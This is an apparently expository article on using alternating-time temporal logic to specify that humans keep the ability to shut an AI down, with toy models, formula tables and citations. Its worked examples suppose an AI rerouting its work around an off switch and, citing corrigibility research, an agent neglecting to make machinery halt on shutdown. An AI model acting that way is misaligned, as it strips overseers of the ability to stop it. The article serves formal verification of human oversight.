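# Specifying that humans can shut an AI down at every future time: nested ability formulas in alternating-time temporal logic

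## What it means for humans to be able to force a shutdown

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about over time, whatever the other agents do. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced it at a conference in 1997 and reworked it in the journal article *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), whose definitions later work generally follows. An ATL statement is true or false of a model, which is a simplified description of a system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A program can compute whether a statement is true of a given model. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a tool for checking agents' strategic abilities, and *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of the logic.

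Alur and colleagues had hardware, communication protocols and controllers in mind, but their definitions are general enough to apply to the question of whether the people responsible for an AI system can force it to stop, and whether they will still be able to do so later. The 2002 article does not discuss this question. The shutdown examples below apply its definitions to it.

### An off switch that works today

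A successful test of an off switch shows only that the switch worked that day. By the time anyone needs it, the AI system may have moved some of its work to other machines or started programs that the switch does not reach. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) notes that companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers, so no single switch can turn it off. According to the same article, researchers do not yet know whether humans could stop a system designed to evade them.

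Lawmakers have started to demand a lasting ability to shut AI down. The AI Kill Switch Act, which US representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced, would require the developers of the most advanced models to keep the means to slow them down, suspend them or switch them off in an emergency, according to Lieu's office. Lieu and Moran also want the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a shutdown, DW reported. ATL is a language for describing the technical means to carry out such an order, which are separate from the legal authority to give it.

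*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses "corrigible" for a system that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or turn it off. Such a system should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about it, and it must preserve their ability to shut it down even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Their paper also describes a case in which humans gradually lose that ability although nobody tampers with the button. The agent has one utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) for normal operation and another for shutdown, and a correction term makes its expected score the same whether or not somebody presses the button. It stops when it observes a press, and it will not give up any expected score to make a press less likely. Suppose it begins a construction project and writes the software that runs the heavy machinery. Making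 the machines halt on a shutdown signal would take a little extra time. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not spend that time, however little, because the correction term makes up for whatever it would lose in the shutdown case by neglecting the machines, and it still benefits from the time saved. Pressing the button would then stop the agent but not the machines.

That argument concerns what an agent has reason to do, but the truth of an ATL formula depends only on which actions each party has and the states those actions lead to.

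### From possible to enforceable

ATL grew out of older temporal logics, which add expressions such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for specifying computer systems, is used to state what holds on every run of a system. Computation tree logic (CTL) lets the writer choose between "on all paths" and "on some path", where a path is one possible course of events.

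Neither "on all paths, the AI is off at some time" nor "on some path, the AI is off at some time" captures an off switch. The first would force the AI to shut down eventually, which nobody wants. The second can be true even if the shutdown depends on the AI's help.

Alur and colleagues ran into the same gap in a check on the memory system of a multiprocessor. The engineers wanted to exclude deadlocks in which some processor is permanently blocked from a memory cell. In CTL they could require only that the processors together could always let the blocked one through, which Alur and colleagues call collaborative possibility. They wanted the adversarial requirement that the processor gets access no matter what the other processors do. Expressing this requires a logic whose models specify who makes which choice. The models of LTL and CTL don't, because they treat a system as a single whole that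 moves from state to state.

### The model: states, players and simultaneous choices

ATL formulas therefore describe a *concurrent game structure*, which consists of

- a finite set of players (also called agents);
- a finite set of states;
- a set of propositions, which are basic facts such as "the AI is off", and a labelling that fixes which of them are true in each state;
- for each player in each state, at least one available action;
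- a transition function δ, which takes a state and one action from every player and returns the next state.

The players choose their actions simultaneously, and their combined choice determines the next state, so nothing happens by chance. A modeller who does not know how the environment will behave adds it as another player with its own actions.

The main example has two players, the humans (H) and the AI system (AI), and four states. In s0 the off switch works. In s1 the AI has rerouted part of its work around the switch, and the humans can still restore the connection. In s2 the rerouting is complete and the connection can no longer be restored. In the state off, the AI has stopped, and the proposition "off" is true only in this state. In s0 and s1 the humans may wait, press the switch or restore the connection, while the AI may work or reroute.

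| State | Humans' action | Next state if the AI works | Next state if the AI reroutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | wait | s0 | s1 |
| s0 | press | off | off |
| s0 | restore | s0 | s0 |
| s1 | wait | s1 | s2 |
| s1 | press | s1 | s2 |
| s1 | restore | s0 | s0 |
| s2 | any | s2 | s2 |
| off | any | off | off |

The humans' best move is to press in s0 and to restore in s1. Each works even if the AI reroutes in the same step. Pressing in s1 achieves nothing and uses up a step in which the AI may complete its rerouting.

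### Strategies and the paths they leave open

A *strategy* for a player is a rule that prescribes an action in every situation the player may meet. Alur and colleagues let the rule depend on the whole history of states so far. A *memoryless* strategy, such as "press in s0, restore in s1" for H, depends only on the current state. For ATL as defined here, both kinds of strategy make exactly the same formulas true, as Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015) also note in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*.

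The equivalence is compatible with memory being useful, because memory can help against a particular opponent without guaranteeing success, and ATL formulas concern guarantees. Bulling and colleagues describe a prisoner, Frank, who needs the guard Charlie to keep quiet while he slips through one of two exits. Suppose Charlie raises the alarm the first time Frank appears at each exit and afterwards keeps quiet at the rear one. If Frank remembers where he has been, he can show himself at both exits and then leave by the rear. Without memory, he will never get out. But even with memory he can't guarantee his escape, because Charlie might always raise the alarm.

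Given a starting state q and a strategy for each member of a group C, called a coalition, the *outcome paths* are all the infinite sequences of states that start in q and can occur when the members of C follow their strategies and everybody else does anything the model allows. This set is written out(q, f), where f stands for the strategies of C. If H follows "always wait" from s0, the set contains the path that stays in s0 forever, the path that goes straight to s1 and then s2, and every path that stays in s0 or s1 for some time before moving on. If H follows "always press" from s0, the set contains only the path s0, off, off, and so on.

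### The truth conditions

The operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ means "coalition C has a strategy that guarantees, whatever the others do, that ...". In ATL a temporal operator follows it immediately. X means "in the next state", F "now or at some later time" and G "now and at all later times". Write λ for a path, λ[0] for its first state, λ[1] for the next, and so on, and let φ be any formula. Then:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ is true in q if C has strategies f such that, on every path λ in out(q, f), φ is true in λ[1].
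- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true in q if C has strategies f such that, on every path λ in out(q, f), φ is true in λ[i] for at least one i ≥ 0.
- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true in q if C has strategies f such that, on every path λ in out(q, f), φ is true in λ[i] for every i ≥ 0.

A fourth operator, U ("until"), covers cases such as "the AI stays in s0 until it is off". Alur and colleagues treat U as basic and define F φ as "true until φ". The connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) work as in ordinary logic. A larger logic, ATL*, allows temporal operators to be combined freely after a single ⟨⟨C⟩⟩.

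Because the strategy is quantified first, the same strategy must succeed on every path it leaves open. The position i in the condition for F is quantified last, so φ may become true at different moments on different paths, and the formula sets no deadline. Since φ may be any formula, it may contain another ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, and this nesting later makes it possible to describe abilities that humans will still have.

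The railway crossing in the 2002 article illustrates such formulas. A train may request entry to a gate, and a controller may grant, deny or delay the request. When the train is inside the gate, ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X out-of-gate is true, because the controller can reopen the gate to new requests, and in the model the train is then outside at the next step. When the train is outside and the controller has not granted it entry, ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in-gate is false, because the controller can deny every request forever. The two together can get the train into the gate, so ⟨⟨train, controller⟩⟩F in-gate is true.

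### Nobody and everybody as coalitions

ATL's ability operator reduces to a CTL path quantifier for two coalitions, the empty one and the one containing all agents. The empty coalition ∅ has no strategies to choose, so it restricts nothing, and its outcome paths are all the paths from the given state. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ therefore means CTL's "on all paths". When the coalition contains all agents, their strategies together determine a single path, and every path the model allows results from some choice of strategies. The operator for the full coalition therefore means CTL's "on some path". Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga's *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies* accordingly uses CTL's letters A and E as abbreviations for the two operators. If a structure has only one player, these are the only coalitions, so ATL and CTL are the same logic.

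In the main example, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F off is false in s0 because the humans may wait forever while the AI works. ⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩F off is true in s0. Here ⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩ means "on some path" because the humans and the AI are the only players. If there were a third player, such as a cloud provider that could keep the servers running, ⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩ would mean that the humans and the AI together can ensure the outcome whatever the provider does.

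The formula for the off switch is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, or *shutdown ability*, rather than either extreme. It means that the humans can force the AI off, starting now. In the main example it is true in the same states as "on some path, off", but a small change to the example makes the two differ. If the humans have no restore action in s1, and a press there leads to off if the AI works and to s2 if it reroutes, then there is a path from s1 to off. That path depends on the AI's choice, so the humans have no shutdown ability in s1.

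### Ability against everything the AI could do

As Bulling and colleagues explain, this assumes that everyone outside the coalition is part of one collective adversary, however they would in fact behave. The definition contains no goals or probabilities and does not assume the adversary is rational. An AI that would never reroute has the same row of actions in the table as one that would reroute at the first chance, and the same formulas are true of both.

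For shutdown, this strictness is mostly an advantage. Checking the formula doesn't require knowing what the AI wants, which is hard to establish. It also makes no difference to ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ whether the AI sees or predicts the humans' move before choosing its own, because the humans' strategy has to succeed against every reply. Alur and colleagues point out another advantage over CTL. If a component can force an outcome on its own, it can still force it as part of a larger system, whereas a CTL claim that some path exists may be true of the component alone but false once other parts constrain it. So if humans can force a shutdown whatever the environment does, they still can after more software is added to it.

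However, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off can be false even where people would in practice succeed in shutting the AI down. Suppose there are two off switches, and at each step the humans press one while the AI guards one. Pressing the unguarded switch turns the AI off, and otherwise nothing changes. For any rule the humans follow, there is a course of events in which the AI always guards the switch they press, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false. Yet the AI cannot guarantee that it stays on, since for any rule it follows, the humans may press the other switch. If the humans tossed a coin at each step, and the AI had to choose without seeing the result, the chance of ten failures in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Alur and colleagues give an abstract one-step example of the same kind and observe that such cases cannot arise if the players take turns. So when both sides move at once, "the humans cannot force a shutdown"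 does not imply "the AI can prevent one", and the second claim needs its own formula, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G ¬off.

Treating the humans as one player assumes that they can coordinate, as if a single person chose the actions of the operators, managers and data-centre staff.

### Shutdown ability in the main example

With four states, the check takes a few lines by hand. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in the state off because F includes the present moment.

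The humans press in s0. The table has "off" in both columns for that action, so the only outcome path is s0, off, off, ..., and the formula is true.

In s1 they restore, which leads to s0 whether the AI works or reroutes, and then they press. Again there is a single outcome path, s1, s0, off, off, ..., although the AI had two real choices along the way. The formula is true, and the memoryless strategy "press in s0, restore in s1" is the witness for both states. The strategy "always press" fails from s1, because the system stays in s1 forever if the AI keeps working, and it can also move to s2. The formula is still true, because the definition requires only that some strategy succeeds. The definition also assumes that the humans can tell s0 from s1, which would be doubtful if the switch looked intact in both states.

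In s2 every combination of actions leads back to s2. Whatever strategy the humans adopt, the only path is s2, s2, s2, ..., on which the AI is never off, so the formula is false.

Suppose the humans wait twice while the AI reroutes twice. The system passes from s0 to s1 to s2, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in s0 and s1 but false from s2 on. The AI has not blocked any press, because nobody pressed. Checking this formula in s0 or s1 would show that it is true there but would not reveal that the humans are about to lose the ability to force a shutdown. A formula checked in s0 can detect this loss in advance only if it depends on what the humans can still force in later states, which requires nesting one statement of ability inside another.

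## Writing a formula for an option that stays open

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in s0 because it requires only one successful strategy, even though two rounds of waiting can end in s2. To rule out losing the ability to shut the AI down, a formula has to require that ability in later states as well as in the present one. In ATL, this means putting ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off under the operator G.

Corrigibility already includes this requirement informally. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for it. The formulas below concern the last, that the programmers keep their ability to correct the system or shut it down as it evolves. The 2026 paper stays close to the first, that the system tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. So does Elliott Thornley's formulation, which the paper modifies. In that formulation, an agent must shut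 down when somebody presses a button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

### Four candidate formulas

The coalition in front of G is the one that must keep the option open. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, give several formulas in which one agent can give another an ability or take one away. In an internet protocol example, a sender can ensure that whenever it sends a packet, the receiver has a strategy to eventually acknowledge it: ⟨⟨sender⟩⟩G(send → ⟨⟨receiver⟩⟩F ack). In an election example, a voter can ensure that a coercer never has a strategy for punishing her exactly when she fails to vote for his candidate.

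For the shutdown of an AI, there are four natural candidates.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | Persistent shutdown ability: whatever anyone does, the humans can still force the AI off in every later state |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | Maintainable shutdown ability: the humans can leave the AI running and keep the option open, provided they act to keep it |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | The AI has a way of acting that keeps the humans' option open, whatever the humans do |
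| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | The AI can bring about a state in which the humans have lost the option, whatever the humans do |

The formula for persistent shutdown ability has the same form as the one Alur and colleagues wrote for a multiprocessor memory, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write), where a is the processor that the others must not be able to block.

Maintainable shutdown ability is true in a state q if the humans have a strategy f such that, for every path λ in out(q, f) and every position i, the AI is running in λ[i] and the humans have some strategy g that leads to off on every path in out(λ[i], g). The strategy g may differ from one state to the next, and it need not agree with f. The humans follow f to keep the shutdown option open and would follow g to use it. Standard ATL lets them switch from f to g at any moment.

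### The formulas in the main example

| Formula | s0 | s1 | s2 | off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | true | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | false | false | false | true |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | true | true | false | false |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | true | true | false | true |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | false | false | true | false |

The first row comes from the previous section, and the others follow from it.

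Persistent shutdown ability is false in s0 because of the path s0, s1, s2, however unlikely that path is and even if the humans would have to be careless to end up on it. It is also false in s1, which can lead to s2, and in s2, where the humans can no longer shut the system down. It is true in off, because the system never leaves that state and F includes the present moment.

The formula for maintainable shutdown ability is true in s0 and s1 because the humans can restore at every step, which keeps the system in s0 or returns it there from s1. They can also wait in s0 and restore only in s1. The AI can then move the system to s1 repeatedly but never to s2, and the humans have shutdown ability in both s0 and s1. The formula is false in s2 because the humans have no shutdown ability there, and false in off because the AI is not running.

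The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in s0 and s1 because the AI can always choose to work. If it does, the system can only stay in s0 or go to off from s0. From s1 it can stay in s1 or return to s0, and from there go to off. The humans have shutdown ability in all of these states. The formula is false in s2 because the humans already lack that ability there. It is true in off because there is only one path from off, and the humans have the ability all along it.

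The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in s0 and s1, because humans can keep the system out of s2 by restoring at every step, whatever the AI does. It is true in s2, where humans have already lost the option, and false in off.

In s0, the four nested formulas are false, true, true and false. Persistent shutdown ability is false, so the humans can lose the option to shut the AI down. Maintainable shutdown ability is true, so they lose it only if they fail to act, and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, so the loss also requires the AI to reroute.

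The last entry does not show that the option is safe. Alur and colleagues point out that if a condition φ is true on every path of a system, no component can violate φ on its own, but φ can still fail on some path when no single component can violate it. In the main example, the AI cannot end the humans' option by itself, and the humans cannot end it by waiting if the AI keeps working, but the two together can end it in two steps.

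### Keeping the option without using it

Maintainable shutdown ability contains the clause ¬off. Without that clause, the formula would be ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, "the humans can see to it that they can always force a shutdown". If off is permanent, this shorter formula is true in exactly the same states as ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, so the nesting adds nothing.

If ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in a state, the humans have a strategy that leads to off on every path from that state. In each state along the way, the rest of that strategy still leads to off, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true there too. It remains true after shutdown because the AI stays off and F includes the present. The same strategy therefore makes ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off true. The converse holds because G also includes the present. So the two formulas are equivalent, and the humans can satisfy the nested one by shutting the AI down straight away.

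The clause ¬off excludes this solution. It makes a difference when the humans must use the option now or lose it. Without the restore action in the main example, the humans can still press in s0, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, and so is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. But if they wait and the AI reroutes, the system moves to s1, from which no path leads to off. Maintainable shutdown ability is therefore false in s0, as it should be, since the humans cannot both leave the AI running and be sure of stopping it later.

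Ågotnes and colleagues discuss the opposite case, in which an agent can preserve an option only by never using it. Their model has one agent and a shared resource. In the starting state, the agent can stay where it is or take the resource. If the agent takes the resource, it loses control of it one step later and can never get it back. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p, where p means that agent a controls the resource, is true at the start, but only because the agent can stay put forever. They find this reading counterintuitive for a resource that the agent wants to use repeatedly. It is less troubling for a shutdown, because people hope never to need an off switch, and one use may be enough.

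The argument about the shorter formula also has a consequence for ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off. As long as the humans can force a permanent shutdown, the AI cannot guarantee that they will lose the option, because they may use it first. So if off is permanent, this formula is true exactly where ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false, as the table for the main example shows. Whether the AI can put the humans under pressure is a separate matter, for which the following formula is more informative:

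⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F(off ∨ ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off)

It means that the AI can force a state in which the humans either have shut it down or no longer can. In the original main example it is false in s0, because the humans can keep restoring forever. Without the restore action it is true in s0, because the AI can reroute, and the humans must either press in that same step or lose the option.

This formula and maintainable shutdown ability can both be false in a running system. Suppose the switch depends on two cables. At each step the humans may either press the switch, which works at once, or guard one cable while the AI attacks one. An attack on the unguarded cable disables the switch for good. The humans cannot be sure of keeping the option, because any plan for guarding the cables is defeated by some sequence of attacks. The AI cannot be sure of forcing a decision either, since the humans may happen to guard the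 right cable every time. Finding this formula false therefore doesn't show that the humans can keep the option, and the formula for the humans has to be checked directly.

### Why it is not enough that shutdown stays possible

Before ATL, the usual way to state that an option stays open was the CTL formula AG EF p, which means "from every reachable state, some path leads to p". Engineers use it to require that a system can always return to a known state. Mike Gordon's computer science lecture slides at Cambridge give the example AG(EF Restart), which means that from any state the system can reach one where Restart is true.

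The formula AG EF p does not require p ever to happen. Teaching slides from TU Graz (2024) give a small model in which it is true even though the system can stay in its first state forever without reaching p. An off switch likewise has to remain available while nobody uses it.

Gordon also shows that LTL, which describes single runs, cannot express such a property. His model has a state without p, in which the system can stay or from which it can move to a second state, where p is true, so p always stays reachable. Deleting the second state leaves a smaller model in which the system can only stay where it is and p is never reachable. Every run of the smaller model is also a run of the larger one, and an LTL formula is true of a model if it is true on all its runs. Every LTL formula that is true of the larger model is therefore true of the smaller one as well, so no LTL formula means "p always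 stays reachable".

If an AI runs for a year and nobody presses the shutdown switch, the log of that year could be the same whether or not the switch worked. Whether humans could have shut the AI down depends on what would have happened if somebody had pressed the switch, so the evidence has to come from tests or from a model of the system.

AG EF off is still too weak, because the path to off may depend on the AI's cooperation. The main example doesn't show this, because no path leads out of s2, so AG EF off is false in s0, as is persistent shutdown ability. If we change one row of the transition table so that a press in s2 leads to off when the AI works and leaves the system in s2 when it reroutes, then a path to off exists from every state, and AG EF off is true everywhere. But ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in s2, since the AI can reroute whenever the humans press, so persistent shutdown ability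 is false in s0.

The gap between the two formulas has an exact description. Among the examples that Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici discuss is a ministry of education that should give everybody fair access to university. Their formula for this is that the ministry can ensure, for every student at all times, that if there is some path on which the student gains admission, then the student has a strategy to gain admission. Applied to shutdown, and with the empty coalition in place of the ministry, the pattern becomes

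⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩F off → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off)

This means that the humans can enforce shutdown wherever it is possible. Together with AG EF off, which requires a path to off from every reachable state, this condition is equivalent to persistent shutdown ability. If both hold, the humans can enforce shutdown in every reachable state. Conversely, if they can enforce shutdown in every reachable state, then a path to off exists from each one, so both conditions hold.

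The decomposition helps to find out what went wrong. In the original main example, the formula with the arrow is true in s0 and AG EF off is false, because there is a state in which shutdown is impossible whatever anyone does. Repairing the off switch would address this. In the modified example, AG EF off is true and the formula with the arrow is false, because there is a state in which shutdown depends on the AI's cooperation. That problem calls for taking a choice away from the AI.

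### Immediate options and lasting shutdowns

F sets no deadline, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true even if a shutdown takes a thousand steps. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off requires that the humans can shut the AI down in one step. In the main example, this formula is true in s0, where a press works at once, and in the state off. It is false in s1, because the humans have to restore the connection before they can press.

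The difference between F and X matters more once the formula is inside another one. To satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off), the humans can wait in s0 and react when the system moves to s1. To satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off), they have to restore at every step in s0, whether or not the AI has done anything, because a single step in s1 violates the formula. In a system of this kind, an organisation that insists on an immediate off switch would therefore need continuous maintenance, whereas one that accepts a short delay can make do with monitoring and prompt repair.

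In the railway crossing that Alur and colleagues describe, the formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(in-gate → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩X out-of-gate) requires that whenever the train is in the gate, the controller can force it out at the next step. Writers of shutdown formulas can add a similar condition to limit the requirement to situations where it matters, such as states in which the AI is connected to the internet.

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off only requires the AI to be off at some moment, so the shutdown that the humans can force may last only one step. The state off in the main example is permanent by definition, but real systems restart. Suppose that before the humans press, the AI leaves behind a program that can start it again, and the model treats the restart as an action of the AI that leads from off to s2. The formula is still true in s0, and even in off itself, one step before the restart.

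A lasting shutdown requires a further level of nesting:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off means that the humans can force the system into a state from which the AI stays off on every path. With the leftover program, this is false in s0. An intermediate version, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨H⟩⟩G off, means that the humans can turn the AI off and then keep it off by continued effort. It would be true if they could block the restart at each step, say by keeping the power disconnected. To require that a lasting shutdown stays available, one puts the first formula after ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, which gives ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off.

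⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off means that the humans can ensure that the AI reaches a state from which it will stay off whatever anyone does. This is slightly stronger than the claim that the humans can ensure that the AI is off from some time on. Suppose the AI is off, but a leftover program can restart it once, at any time, for a single step. On every path the AI is eventually off for good, so the weaker claim holds. But on the path where the program never restarts the AI, a restart always remains possible, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off never becomes true. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby (2008) point out in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL* that ATL cannot express the weaker claim for an arbitrary coalition, though ATL* can. For oversight, the stronger ATL formula is probably the better choice, because it guarantees that a restart eventually becomes impossible.

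### When the humans want to give up the option

Persistent shutdown ability covers every path, including those on which the humans deliberately give up the option. The formula is therefore false if the humans can hand the system over to another organisation, or dismantle the switch because they have come to trust the AI. A writer may want this where the humans have a duty to keep the option, as developers would under the AI Kill Switch Act. In other settings the formula is too strong, because a system fails it even if the option can only be lost through the humans' own decision.

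This problem arises when the humans give up the option for good. A promise not to interrupt the AI for a fixed period does not cause it, because during that period the humans can still plan to press the button as soon as the period ends. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off therefore remains true, and only ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off becomes false.

To allow for this, the model needs a proposition, "waived", that is true once the humans have given up the option by an explicit act. The requirement is then that they keep shutdown ability unless and until they waive it:

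⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off W waived)

The operator W, "weak until", differs from U in that the second condition need never come true. On every path, either the humans have shutdown ability forever, or there is a moment when "waived" is true and they have had the ability at every moment before it. Gordon defines W for CTL by excluding the bad case, and his definition carries over to ATL:

¬⟨⟨H, AI⟩⟩((⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off ∧ ¬waived) U (¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off ∧ ¬waived))

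The formula is true if, on every possible course of events, the humans can shut the AI down from the start and keep that ability unless and until they waive it. If "waived" is false in every state, the formula reduces to persistent shutdown ability.

Suppose the humans have an extra action in s0, waive, which leads to a new permanent state where "waived" is true and the AI can no longer be stopped. If the AI has no reroute action, persistent shutdown ability is false in s0, because the humans may waive, but the weakened formula is true. If the AI has the reroute action, the path s0, s1, s2 is possible, the humans lose the shutdown option along it without waiving it, and the weakened formula is false too. The weakened formula therefore distinguishes a decision to give up control from the involuntary loss that worries people.

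The result depends heavily on which states the modeller labels as waived. If waiting counted as a waiver, the path to s2 would be acceptable, and the formula would no longer detect the loss it was written for. The AI must also be unable to produce a waiver by itself. The modeller can check this with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(¬waived → ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G¬waived), which means that whenever the option has not been waived, the humans can keep it that way forever. Neither formula covers a waiver that the humans grant because the AI has deceived them, since a model of states and actions does not represent why the humans chose as they did. Corrigibility has a separate condition against manipulating or deceiving the programmers.

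The weakened formula works in ordinary ATL because its coalition is the empty one. For other coalitions there is a complication. A developer might want to know whether the AI has a way of acting that preserves the option unless the humans waive it, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off W waived). The obvious translation into ATL's basic operators is

⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off ∨ ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off U waived)

In the example with the waive action, the AI can work at every step, which keeps the option open until the humans waive it, if they ever do. So the formula with W is true in s0. But the left half of the translation is false because the humans may waive the option, and the right half is false because they may never waive it. The AI's strategy allows both kinds of path, while each half requires every path to be of the same kind.

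Laroussinie and colleagues prove that no other translation works. For every n, they construct two states that satisfy the same ATL formulas of length less than n, although a coalition can guarantee a weak-until condition in only one of them. They recommend adding the missing operator to the logic, and anyone who plans to check such formulas should first confirm that the software supports it. The operator is unnecessary if only one player has a choice in each state, because a formula can then state that the other players cannot force the bad case.

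### Choosing a formula

The formulas answer different questions about the same system, and in the main example the answers differ.

| Question | Formula | Answer in s0 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the humans shut the AI down if they start now? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | yes |
| Can they do it in one step? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off | yes |
| Can they shut it down so that nothing can restart it? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off | yes |
| Will they always be able to shut it down, whatever anyone does? | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | no |
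| Will they be able to unless they waive the option? | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off W waived) | no |
| Can they keep the option open and leave the AI running? | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | yes |
| Is there a way for the AI to act that preserves the option? | ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | yes |
| Can the AI force the humans to use the option or lose it? | ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F(off ∨ ¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | no |

Persistent shutdown ability is the natural design requirement for a system, or its weakened version where the humans may legitimately give up control. Neither depends on anyone's good behaviour. If the requirement fails, maintainable shutdown ability is the next property to check, because a strategy that makes it true is also an instruction for the operators. In the main example, the instruction is to restore the connection as soon as the system enters s1.

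The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in s0 even if the AI will in fact reroute at the first opportunity, so it is informative mainly when it is false. In that case, no change in the AI's behaviour would be enough to protect the option, and the designers have to look for the weakness elsewhere, for example in what the operators can do by accident.

The most urgent case is a running system in which ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true and maintainable shutdown ability is false. The humans can still stop the AI, but they have no guaranteed way to keep that option while they postpone the decision. To avoid the risk of losing it, they have to shut the AI down now.

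## Deciding whether a chosen strategy stays binding inside the formula

Standard ATL lets the humans drop the strategy that keeps the AI running and switch to one that shuts it down. It also lets the AI drop its own strategy. In ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, the AI chooses a strategy meant to keep the humans able to shut it down, but the nested ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true only if the humans can succeed against everything the AI could do, including actions its chosen strategy rules out.

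Ågotnes and colleagues call such strategies revocable. They also develop irrevocable strategies, which stay in force inside every nested formula. They compare the standard rule with quantifiers in ordinary logic. In ∃x(x = 1 ∧ ∃x x = 0), the second ∃x overrides the first, so the formula is true in arithmetic although no number equals both 1 and 0. A nested ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ overrides an earlier ⟨⟨H⟩⟩ in the same way. But game theorists usually understand a strategy as a complete plan for all future situations, and a player who follows one such plan cannot also follow another.

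### Fixing a coalition's choices in the model

A *model update* makes a chosen strategy binding. Given a model M and a memoryless strategy f for a coalition C, the update M † f is the same as M except that in every state each member of C has only one available action, the one that f prescribes.

In IATL, the logic with memoryless irrevocable strategies, ⟨⟨C⟩⟩G φ is true in a state q if C has a memoryless strategy f such that φ is true in every state on every path in out(q, f), evaluated in the updated model M † f. Standard ATL evaluates φ in the original model M. The clauses for X and U differ from those of standard ATL in the same way.

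In the shared resource example, the agent can take the resource only once. Standard ATL makes ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p true at the start because an agent that plans to stay put could still change its mind. The formula is false in IATL because if the agent commits to staying put, the update removes the action of taking the resource, and if it commits to taking the resource, it cannot get the resource back afterwards.

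Maintainable shutdown ability, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off), has the same structure. It is true in s0 of the main example if the humans may change strategy later. If they may not, they have to commit to a strategy under which the AI is never off, such as "always restore". The updated model then contains no press, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in it. With irrevocable strategies the whole formula is false in every model, because a strategy that guarantees ¬off forever excludes a shutdown. Jamroga and Murano (2014) show in *On Module Checking and Strategies* that a similar formula, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G(p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p), is satisfiable in standard ATL but not if strategies are irrevocable.

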